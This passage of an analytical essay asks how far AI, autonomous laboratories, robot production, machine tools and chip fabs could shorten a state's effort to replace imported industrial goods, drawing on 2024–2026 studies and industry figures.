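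Later that year the A-Lab team reported that it had made 43 new materials. Chemists at Princeton and University College London disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluding that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The computer had predicted crystals in which each kind of atom has its own fixed positions. In the known versions, different atoms share the same positions at random, and the two are easy to confuse in X-ray measurements. Chemistry World reported that Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, published further data to support the original claim but agreed that a person could have analysed the samples better. The A-Lab paper was later corrected.

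The dispute over novelty matters less to a state that wants to replace an import than it did to chemists, because the state wants to make a known material, and the robots did make compounds without a person at the bench. The misidentification is more worrying, because a manufacturer has to know exactly what it has made. If a laboratory runs a hundred times as many tests but misreads many of the results, it will learn much less than a hundred times as fast.

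As of 2026, the A-Lab is fast but still depends on people. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, it runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container can stop it until a graduate student wakes up and fixes the problem. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, credits it with dozens of compounds, some of which may be new to science.

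Biology has produced the most impressive results of 2026. OpenAI connected an AI agent to the robotic laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. The agent tested more than 36,000 different reactions over several rounds and brought the cost 40 percent below a published benchmark. Lila Sciences, a start-up, says its AI developed an experimental cancer therapy at about 1 percent of the cost of the leading effort. In both cases the AI chose or improved what was tested, rather than only following instructions.

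Protein reactions suit this approach unusually well. Ginkgo's robots handle plates of 384 tiny samples, so 36,000 reactions fill fewer than 100 plates. The same number of wafer tests, at $1,000 each, would cost $36 million, and each test would occupy an expensive machine. The agent also started from a published method, whereas a company that guards how its material is made would publish as little as possible. Even in medicine, whole projects have not yet sped up as much as laboratory work. Roche said in March that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 percent faster, far less than a tenfold gain.

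Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, calls the distance between designing a molecule and making it the "execution gap". Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, recalls a robotic system that made drug molecules by AI-designed reactions, but only within narrow limits. AI-written recipes tend to leave out details that a chemist needs, and a robot that handles ordinary samples well can fail with sticky powders or thick liquids. Better robots would solve some of this. For now, a robot laboratory can search quickly among the things it was built to make, but a state replacing an unfamiliar process might first have to build a new laboratory for it.

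AI can also design a process in simulation before anyone builds a laboratory. *Context is all you need* (2026) used standard problems, such as mixtures of acetone and chloroform, to test AI agents that design chemical plants. It replaced the names of the chemicals with letters so that the agents had to reason about the process instead of recalling it, which makes the test more relevant to unpublished processes. But these were common engineering problems, and a simulator is only as good as its data on how the substances behave. For a guarded process, some of those data may belong to the foreign supplier.

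### How far thinking can replace testing

The optimistic reply is that vastly more thinking can make up for slow tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI researchers could reanalyse old data and simulate many experiments, and that it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful physical ones. Its model can be written as

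speed of progress ∝ (*C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3)^0.75

where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical work and equipment. (The full model also makes progress harder as technology advances, which the sums here leave out.) If *P* stays the same, a tenfold speed-up needs about 80 times as much thinking. That would be easy to supply, because even the paper's conservative scenario has AI research effort growing ten-millionfold in a decade.

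The result depends on how the formula combines thinking and testing. It multiplies them, which sets the elasticity of substitution between them at one, so enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of tests. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, the bracket becomes 1/(0.7/*C* + 0.3/*P*), and unlimited thinking with the same number of tests makes research only about 2.5 times faster. With ten times as many tests as well, research becomes about 14 times faster. The right elasticity surely differs between products, and it is probably lower for an etching process than for a computer program. The paper itself considers a less favourable model in which AI soon runs out of work it can do in parallel, and concedes that the case for a tenfold speed-up is then no longer clear.

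This argument should also be applied to imports with caution because the paper forecasts average progress across all technology, with a smaller speedup in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Rapid advances in mathematics and computing could raise the average enough to make the forecast correct even if a state were still waiting for the next test batch of a chemical it lacked.

Testing limits how fast a single project can move. Suppose the 18 months of research consist of 26 rounds, and in each round engineers spend one week interpreting results and planning, then two weeks making and testing samples.

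| What AI and robots change | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 3 | 18 |
| AI interprets and plans at once | 26 | 2 | 12 |
| AI also halves the number of rounds | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| Robots also cut each test to half a week | 13 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Only the last row reaches the tenfold speed-up of the original timeline. Robots can easily shorten a two-week test if the delay comes from people preparing samples and going home at night, but they can do much less if the time is needed to grow a crystal or check that a coating survives heat. Testing more samples per round would also reduce the number of rounds, but only up to a point, since the results of one round guide the choice of samples for the next.

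Research might therefore take 6 to 12 months in many cases, rather than less than two months. That would extend the schedule in the middle column of the original timeline from about 38 months to between 42 and 48. This change is modest, but missing know-how could also lengthen the ramp-up. The problems with Fogbank arose in a finished plant, where each failed batch delayed all the later steps.

### Data that suppliers keep

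AI does best where someone has already collected good data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that experiments would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did in one. But Brad Ringeisen, who heads the Innovative Genomics Institute, told Scientific American that AlphaFold worked because it had a large, carefully curated and relevant dataset. For photoresist or lithography optics, the nearest equivalent is the record of many years of production, including the failures, and it is held by the foreign firms that the leading state wants to replace.

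Some of the missing knowledge concerns the factory rather than the product. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, a review of the coatings that chipmakers use with extreme ultraviolet light, explains that mass production limits chemists' choices even as they design a material's molecules. The coating's viscosity, how fast its solvent evaporates and how far acid spreads through it must all suit the production line. A team that perfects a recipe in the laboratory before considering the factory may have to redesign the molecule. AI could account for all these limits from the start only if it had information about them.

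AI can learn directly from skilled people who are willing to help. Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference*, turned instructional repair videos into structured descriptions that a computer can search and check. The result is an early step because the videos were a stand-in for factory work. The method also needs footage of people who already know how to do the job, which the maker of a guarded process won't supply to a country it is cutting off.

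Once an AI system has learned a process, though, it can pass the skill on far more easily than people can. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) points out that human tacit knowledge usually spreads slowly from person to person, while a machine's can be copied at low cost without anyone having to put it into words. A leading state's tenth plant could start with everything the AI had learned in the first nine. This would speed up expansion after the first working plant more than it would speed up getting that plant to run. The same study describes NotCo, a food company whose AI, Giuseppe, invents recipes. For chocolate, NotCo's AI business has announced a partnership with Barry Callebaut, which contributes its factories and a century of experience.

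The United States could probably recover much of its missing know-how by hiring engineers in allied countries or forming partnerships with their employers. China has a broader manufacturing base, so it is better able to absorb know-how for most products. But the know-how it needs most, for advanced chipmaking machines, belongs mainly to firms whose governments restrict their sales to China.

### Why software is easier to copy

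AI has made much faster progress in reverse engineering software, where an analyst works out how a finished program functions without its original source code. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models two small programs that human analysts had already studied. Like the humans, the models could inspect the code but not run it. Each model made five attempts at each program, and a grader scored its reports on the same seven points that the humans had to understand. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts on both programs and worked much faster. Larger programs remain harder. Depending on the type, between 2 and 39 percent of real programs were too big to fit in a model's working memory all at once, even with room for a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text).

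A finished magnet contains only traces of the temperatures and timings that produced it, whereas a finished program contains all of its own instructions, even if they are hard to read. An AI system rebuilding a program can also run its copy beside the original and compare the results in seconds, at almost no cost, so it can make thousands of wrong guesses and still finish quickly. The maker of a magnet or a photoresist has to produce a batch to check a guess, and may also have to test a part made with it.

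Even software can depend on unwritten knowledge. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that was unaware of an unwritten convention between parts of a larger program. The agent found nothing to suggest that it was missing information, so it didn't look for any. Its code failed every test, which exposed the mistake immediately. An AI system designing a factory process could make the same kind of mistake, but its operators might not learn of it until a customer rejected the product.

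The skill has some direct industrial use, because modern machines run on software. A state that owned a foreign machine could use AI to recover its control program, which might contain settings that took the maker years to find. Both China and the United States could do this, since Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that anyone can download. The recovered program would help the state repair the machine and understand how it works, but the state would still have to make the parts.

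### What would settle the matter

A cheap first test would be to have current AI models play the etching game from 2023 without any data from the expert. If they regularly reached the target for less than $105,000, AI would no longer need an experienced engineer to get started on that kind of problem. However, the simulator leaves out the noise and breakdowns of a real plant.

An AI-led team that reproduced a guarded industrial process without its owner's help would provide much stronger evidence. Photoresist would be a good choice, since even the leading Japanese producer said it needed up to two years to develop a new one. The team could use patents, published papers and samples bought on the market, but no former employees of the supplier and no stolen files. To succeed, it would have to persuade a chipmaker to use its product in regular production, batch after batch. Success within six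 months would considerably strengthen the case for replacement within a few years. If the team had good samples within weeks but then needed two years to make every batch alike, AI would have sped up the research, but most of the delay would remain. The team should also report how many physical tests it ran, because a method that needed 50 tests could be used for far more expensive processes than one that needed 36,000.

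## Robots and machine tools: how fast the machinery could be made at home

A state that knows how to make a product still needs the machines to make it. Binder's growth rates are based on the assumption that home industry can already build these machines. But a robot joint assembled in the United States or Germany may contain a Chinese magnet and a Japanese gearbox. The leading state would then have to import some of the equipment it needs to replace imports.

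### How fast robot production could grow

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly robot output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. They assume ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. They mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only once many capable robots are at work. Their estimates therefore cover the first few years of an industrial explosion, when an embargo would hurt most.

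| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The trend in humanoid robots is a poor guide to future growth, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Quadrupeds are better evidence, since customers use them for inspection and security. Robotic arms do far more factory work than either, but production of them has grown slowly because the market is mature and demand is steady. Their growth rate is therefore little evidence of how fast makers could expand if they had to.

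To estimate the effect of a sudden surge in demand, Denain and Rivière compare growth before and after past shocks, mostly wars. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it, while the figures for Soviet tanks were 1.32 and 1.91. In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so the same boost would raise that to 3.2- to 5-fold. Denain and Rivière put the resulting doubling time at 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for drones, robot arms and wheeled robots.

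The method assumes that a shock speeds up a fast-growing industry by the same factor as a slow-growing one. That is doubtful, because an industry that already doubles every ten months probably has fewer idle suppliers. On the other hand, the range leaves out the wartime case most like import replacement. After Japan cut off natural rubber from South-East Asia, American output of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold a year, though the country still needed four years to build the industry from near zero.

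Building new factories delays any surge in production. In China a plant usually takes 10 to 12 months to build and can take as little as 6 to 9. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though American firms can convert a car plant in 6 to 10 months. The scale of the work is manageable. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

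The tightest limit on building humanoid robots is the supply of reducers, gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 simple humanoids at six per robot. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four needed per robot. The supply of strain wave gears, which fit into tight joints such as wrists, would be enough for a million robots. Most other parts are plentiful. For example, a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of the world's cameras.

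The true ceiling is lower today, because this calculation assigns every reducer in the world to humanoids, and factory robots need them too. Giving humanoids skilful hands would lower it further. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has 28 actuators (motorized joints) in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Denain and Rivière think the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if other makers copied such hands. But many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't need such hands, and better software has let robots with simple grippers do precise work.

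Analysts disagree about how fast reducer output could grow. Denain and Rivière point out that reducers need accuracy in micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of chipmaking, and no clean rooms. They expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and consider a 10- to 30-fold rise plausible after a demand shock. McKinsey is more cautious about strain wave gears, because each new line needs dedicated tools and measuring equipment, followed by lengthy customer testing. It considers planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push, an even more acute risk because few firms make them and there are few substitutes.

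Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Much of 2028 would go into building plants. They give these ranges for the yearly rate of output at the end of 2030:

| Type of robot | Achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
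| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Wartime growth rates alone would imply 10 to 30 million humanoids, so the shortage of plants and reducers lowers the estimate substantially. The lower figures are still large enough to help the case for fast replacement. If each robot did the work of four full-time employees, as Binder assumes, making 3 million a year would add the equivalent of 12 million workers each time, about as many as American manufacturing employs now.

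But these are world totals, and they depend on Chinese factories and open trade. An American programme that had lost its Chinese suppliers would start with longer building times and far fewer parts. The scenario also begins with a robot that can do most manual work, which nobody has built yet.

### Robots delivered by late 2026

Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 (Counterpoint Research, 2026) and more than 38,000 in the first nine months (Counterpoint figures in DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). Counterpoint expects over 50,000 for the year, about three times the 2025 total. At that rate, shipments double about every seven months.

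Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 worldwide for the first half of the year. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. The industry body may define a humanoid more broadly. Both articles put China's share of the total at about 97 percent.

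In 2025, the two largest Chinese makers of humanoid robots, AgiBot and Unitree, each shipped over 5,000, while the American companies Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer (Fortune, 2026). Tesla's output of Optimus robots has since risen from a few dozen a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). AgiBot shipped about 370 a week in the first half of 2026, so Tesla may already be building robots at a similar rate. Shipment counts would not show this, because Tesla keeps most of its robots for testing, training and data collection.

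Elon Musk once predicted that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's own factories by the end of 2025. He now expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). The hands are the hardest part of the hardware, some custom gears may not be reliable, and the AI can't yet handle general tasks. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and collect data.

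The same project can be used to check Epoch AI's building times. Tesla stopped making cars on its Fremont line in California in early May 2026 and announced the start of Optimus production there in October, about five months later. That is slightly faster than the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière allow for a conversion. But the line is at least another year from its target rate of 20,000 robots a week, because Tesla is still changing parts of the design. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that output is limited by the slowest part of the supply chain. Even with plenty of money and an existing building, reaching the target rate will take much longer than converting the line.

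Throughout the industry, announced capacity is a poor guide to output. The table compares the two for four makers, using figures from Counterpoint, Denain and Rivière, Lambert and Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

| Maker | Built or delivered | Announced target |
|---|---|---|
| UBTECH (China) | about 1,000 in the first half of 2026 | 5,000 of its factory model in 2026 |
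| Tesla (US) | several hundred a week in August 2026 | over 1,000 a week by the end of 2026, later 20,000 |
| Agility Robotics (US) | 150 to 500 a year | 10,000 a year |
| 1X (US and Norway) | no confirmed number by July 2026 | about 10,000 a year |

### What the robots can do on a real line

Few humanoids do industrial work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and training-data collection. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, a total of about 4,000 robots. TechNode reports a much larger share, 70 percent, for industrial and commercial uses combined, perhaps because paid performances count as commercial.

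One of the best-documented trials was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over eleven months, Figure AI's humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, according to company figures that BMW hasn't disputed. That is one part every 50 seconds, a useful pace for a real line. But the robot worked the equivalent of only 125 of its ten-hour shifts, in a period with more than 200 working days. A person on a forty-hour week would have worked about 50% more hours, and a machine running day and night would have logged about 8,000. Binder's robot does the work of four people, and Figure's fell well short of that even on a single, carefully defined task.

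Agility Robotics has a longer commercial record. Its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia by late 2025. Since early that year, Digit has also worked daily eight-hour shifts at a South Carolina factory owned by the German parts maker Schaeffler. Interesting Engineering counts only a handful of such paid, measured deployments worldwide.

How long robots last matters as much as how fast they are made. Suppose a country wants its number of robots to double every year. If the average robot lasts five years, yearly output has to be about 0.9 times the number in use, with most of it going to growth. If the average robot lasts six months, output has to be about 2.7 times the number in use, so the same growth takes about three times as many reducers, motors and magnets. Musk has listed reliability among the problems Tesla must solve first, including making sure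 a robot doesn't wear out after a month.

A leading state can automate a factory without humanoid robots. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, has run plants for more than two decades where robots make other robots for long stretches with nobody on the floor. People still design the line, maintain it and rebuild it for new products. Such plants show that machines can make more of a familiar product almost unaided, but they are weaker evidence about an unfamiliar product, where most of the work is getting the line to run at all.

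China is also far ahead in these ordinary industrial robots. Its factories installed 354,000 in 2025, compared with almost 38,500 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Chinese makers supplied 55 percent of those installed in China. The federation expects world installations to rise from about 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 8 percent a year. The forecast doesn't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do, so it shows how gradual automation would be without one.

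### Imported parts in home-made robots

Actuators make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. An actuator combines a motor, a reducer, bearings, electronics and an encoder, which measures the joint's position. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* estimates China's share of the world's capacity for several of these parts.

| Component | China's share of capacity | Share elsewhere |
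|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets for motors | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| Precision bearings | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30 percent | 70 percent |

If China stopped selling all four, American robot makers could buy bearings and encoders from Japan and Germany, probably at higher prices and after a wait. Magnets would be much harder to find, since Japan and the United States each have about 3 percent of capacity. The joints also need reducers, whose main foreign supplier is Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan, a US ally. It makes an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world's strain wave gears. American robots depend on Chinese parts today mostly because those parts are cheap and easy to get, though in the case of magnets it is because there are few other sellers.

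Moving the assembly line doesn't remove that dependence. Schaeffler has agreed to supply more than half of the joint actuators for Humanoid, a London start-up, until 2031, under a deal covering at least a million units. The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* points out that an actuator assembled at Schaeffler's German base would still contain a magnet refined in China. According to McKinsey, Musk has said magnet shortages affected Optimus production. American robot output can't safely outpace the mining and refining of magnet metals, which have their own timetable.

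A humanoid built without Chinese parts would cost more, but it is hard to say how much. Bank of America estimated the parts of a China-built humanoid at about $35,000 in 2025, according to Interesting Engineering, while McKinsey gives a range of $30,000 to $150,000 for humanoids in general. These figures cover robots of different sizes and abilities, so the difference between them doesn't measure the added cost of avoiding Chinese parts. Still, $150,000 is a reasonable pessimistic estimate. It is five times what Binder assumed for a robot body, and the economy in his model still grew fast when robots cost ten times his assumed price. A rich state could therefore afford the extra cost if suppliers were willing to sell it the parts.

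The leader could prepare by stockpiling magnets and reducers, or by buying finished Chinese robots while China still sold them. Those robots could help run the first magnet and gear plants, though this would work much better if they lasted years rather than months. The leader could also use fewer of the scarcest parts. A humanoid needs light, powerful motors because it has to carry its own weight, whereas an arm bolted to the floor can use bigger motors with weaker magnets. A country short of magnets might therefore automate its factories with fixed arms and conveyors, and keep humanoids for jobs that need legs.

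China has the stronger position in robot hardware, but it isn't self-sufficient either. Its robot makers still buy Japanese gears, though the Chinese company Leaderdrive has about 10 percent of the world market for strain wave gears and plans to add capacity for another million a year. At Epoch AI's count of twelve per humanoid, the added capacity would supply about 83,000 robots a year. Most humanoid makers also buy their computing modules, above all from the American company Nvidia, and the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan. A Chinese robot maker that lost access to those chips could probably use older ones, with some loss of speed and battery life.

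### Machine tools

Machine tools make the parts of a reducer. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutter, a mill moves a spinning cutter across it, and a grinder finishes the surface with an abrasive wheel. Makers of roller screws and precision bearings use the same kinds of machine, so a state that tried to increase its reducer output tenfold could run short of grinders.

Japan, Germany and Switzerland lead in making the most accurate machine tools. China produces more machine tools than any other country, but it still imports many of its most precise ones and the computers that control them. The United States has a smaller industry and imports a large share of its machine tools, mainly from allies. Both countries also depend on foreign components. McKinsey names Bosch Rexroth of Germany, Hiwin of Taiwan and THK of Japan as the global suppliers of linear guides, the rails along which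 the moving parts of robots and machine tools slide.

An embargo on these machines would threaten China more, because the countries that make the best ones already restrict their sale to it. The Soviet Union faced similar restrictions, and its own mills were too inaccurate to make quiet submarine propellers. In the early 1980s it secretly bought mills from Toshiba Machine of Japan and controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. It preferred this to developing the machines at home, even though its military had first claim on industry.

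Expanding the output of a familiar machine tool is much easier. If a grinder needs 500 hours of work on other machine tools, and each of those can run for 6,000 hours a year, one machine could do the machining for twelve grinders a year. Builders would run short of castings, spindles, guides or skilled assemblers long before machining time. At the start of the Second World War, American builders raised their yearly output several-fold in about three years, mostly by making more of the machines they already knew. Robots could take over much of the assembly, so this part of the evidence favours the fast view.

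The most accurate machines present a different difficulty, because making them usually takes other precise machines, but a country without any could still begin. Nineteenth-century toolmakers made flat surfaces without a flat surface to copy. They compared three metal plates in pairs and scraped off the high spots until every plate fitted both of the others, which happens only when all three are flat. Some builders of high-end machines still scrape surfaces by hand, a skill that relies on tacit knowledge. Software can also help by measuring a machine's errors and adjusting the cutter's path to cancel them, but it is less effective against errors that change from hour to hour as the machine warms up or wears.

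AI could speed up the measuring and correcting considerably, but a gear maker would still want to see a new grinder stay accurate over months of operation before relying on it. A state might therefore multiply its ordinary lathes and mills within a year or two and still wait several years for domestic grinders that match the best Japanese or Swiss ones. In the meantime, it could often use less accurate grinders and run more of them to make up for the extra finished gears it would have to throw away.

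China has a better base for such an effort than the United States. Its metal and machinery makers installed 78,700 industrial robots in 2025, 44 percent more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That is twice as many as all of American industry installed. The United States can wait longer to build its own machine tools, as long as Japan and Germany keep selling to it. It would gain more at first from making its own magnets.

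## Chip plants and lithography: the hardest case

American firms can still buy every machine that an advanced chip plant, or fab, needs, mostly from domestic or allied suppliers, so to replace foreign chips they have to build plants and get them working. China can't buy the best lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and has to recreate them before it can build the most advanced plants.

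### From an empty site to full output

Builders first put up the shell, which contains a cleanroom with filtered air and supplies of very pure water and gases. According to 3DTested, the chipmaker moves in the production machines, known as tools, only once the temperature, pressure and humidity inside are stable. Most tools take hours or days to install and tune, but the best lithography machines take longer. During qualification, engineers run test wafers (the silicon discs that become chips) until the process works and customers can approve their own designs on the line. Output and quality then rise during the ramp-up.

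The first Arizona plant of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC shows how long each step can take for an experienced company building far from home.

| Step | Dates at the first Arizona plant | Months | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | spring 2021 to December 2022 | about 20 | robot crews, prefabricated sections, night work |
| Tools, up to the first test wafers | December 2022 to April 2024 | about 16 | more installers, AI help with faults |
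| Qualification | April to late 2024 | about 7 | better choice of tests, priority for test wafers |
| Ramp-up | late 2024 to at least mid-2026 | 18 or more | AI analysis of defects |

The plant reached volume production about 43 months after construction began. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that it was still increasing output in July 2026.

A wafer takes about 90 days to pass through an advanced fab, because it goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the lithography machines dozens of times. Engineers test short sequences of steps and start new batches before the old ones are done. If they had waited for each batch to finish before changing anything, the seven months of qualification would have allowed only two complete attempts. A wafer spends part of the 90 days in queues, so urgent batches can go through considerably faster when the plant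 is nearly empty. But AI can't speed up a heat treatment or a chemical reaction much without changing the result, and some faults appear only in a finished chip.

The ramp-up is largely a search for the causes of defects. In the simplest model, the share of chips without a defect is

yield = exp(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 61 percent, while a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of about 2 percent. If engineers reduce the defects to 0.1, the yields rise to 90 and 45 percent. (Designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip and sell the rest, so real yields of AI chips are better than this.) A new plant can therefore turn out useful phone chips long before it makes many AI chips, and a state that wants the latter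 has to allow for more of the ramp-up.

If AI and robots cut the shell to 10 months, the tools to 8 and qualification to 5, the time to volume production would fall from 43 months to 23. TSMC may already be that fast at home. It plans another 3-nanometre plant (the number labels a generation of technology, and smaller numbers are newer) in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). That is at most 20 months after the October 2026 report, although TSMC may have prepared the site earlier. Two years seems realistic for a firm that knows the process and can get the tools. Experienced builders and nearby staff account for much of Taiwan's speed, so a country might gain as much from training its construction crews as from replacing them with robots.

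### TSMC's expansion in Arizona

TSMC chose Arizona in 2020 and committed $12 billion (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*). When the first tools arrived, the company raised its plan to $40 billion and promised 3-nanometre production by 2026 (Allcom, *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*). The budget is now $265 billion. TSMC announced the latest $100 billion in July 2026, for at least four more fabs and for packaging plants (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). Faisal counts 12 fabrication and packaging plants in the full plan.

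The first plant has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. This is good evidence that a company can move an advanced process to another continent. It is weaker evidence about replacing a supplier, because the supplier built the plant itself, brought its own engineers and copied a process it was already running.

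Later plants have not gone faster overall. According to the Arizona Technology Council, TSMC began the second plant around the end of 2022 and finished the building in April 2025, when it also broke ground on the third. Chen reports that tools were due to enter the second plant in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027. GeekRadar says TSMC is targeting volume production in the second half of 2027 at the second plant and by the end of the decade at the third. On that schedule, the second plant will take about 55 to 60 months from the start of construction, compared with 43 for the first.

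Much of that extra time resulted from a business decision. The finished shell waited about a year and a half for its production tools. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC had at one stage postponed volume production until 2028, then brought it forward because American customers wanted chips sooner. The work that depends most on experience seems to be getting faster. TSMC took about 23 months to go from the first tools to volume production at the first plant and plans to take 7 to 14 months at the second. If it keeps to that schedule, know-how already in Arizona is saving about a year.

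Some of the work remains in Taiwan. An AI processor combines several pieces of silicon, including fast memory, in one package, and AI chips made in Arizona have had to cross the Pacific for packaging. GeekRadar reports that TSMC began early construction of its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026. The newest processes also start in Taiwan. TSMC plans volume production with its A14 process in 2028 but has given no date for A14 in Phoenix. Even when all the announced plants are complete, Arizona will have only around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips, according to the City of Phoenix.

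If the United States lost access to Taiwan today, it could keep making 4-nanometre chips in Phoenix, and Intel, an American company, has its own advanced fabs. The shortage of AI chips would still be severe. By about 2030 the loss would be much less dangerous, even without any speedup from AI, because several more plants should be running. It is much harder to say whether TSMC's American staff could develop the next process without their colleagues in Taiwan.

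### Workers and Terafab

*US chip factory buildout faces possible delays* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a forecast that American chipmakers could be short of nearly 157,000 skilled workers by 2030, which would slow construction and raise costs. Building the plants takes many more people than running them, but only for a few years. TSMC's Arizona project has already involved 30,000 construction workers, while the company expects its first three plants there to create 6,000 permanent jobs, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (Focal News, 2026).

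If a capable robot could do the work of four people, as Binder assumes, about 39,000 robots could fill a gap of 157,000 workers. Makers shipped about that many humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. The number of robots would therefore not be a serious obstacle, but nobody sells one that can weld gas pipes in a cleanroom or find the fault in an etching machine. AI that guides less experienced technicians could help sooner. Fabs are already highly automated, with overhead vehicles carrying the wafers, so robots would save more labour during construction than afterwards.

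Elon Musk's Terafab, a planned chip complex for his companies Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, will test whether a newcomer can do better. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) puts the investment at $16.8 billion. That is less than the cost of one TSMC plant, since TSMC's $265 billion works out at about $22 billion per plant. Tesla has robots and AI engineers to spare for the project. But unless Terafab uses a new kind of lithography, it will need the same Dutch machines as other chipmakers and will add to the demand for them. Reaching good yields within two years of breaking ground would be strong evidence that AI can make up for a lack of experience in running a fab.

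### How an EUV machine works

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light:

smallest half-pitch = *k* × *λ*/*NA*

The half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines, *λ* is the wavelength, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* depends on the process and is about 0.3 at best. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best, called immersion machines, put a layer of water above the wafer to raise *NA* to 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and, with an *NA* of 0.33, can print a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres in one exposure.

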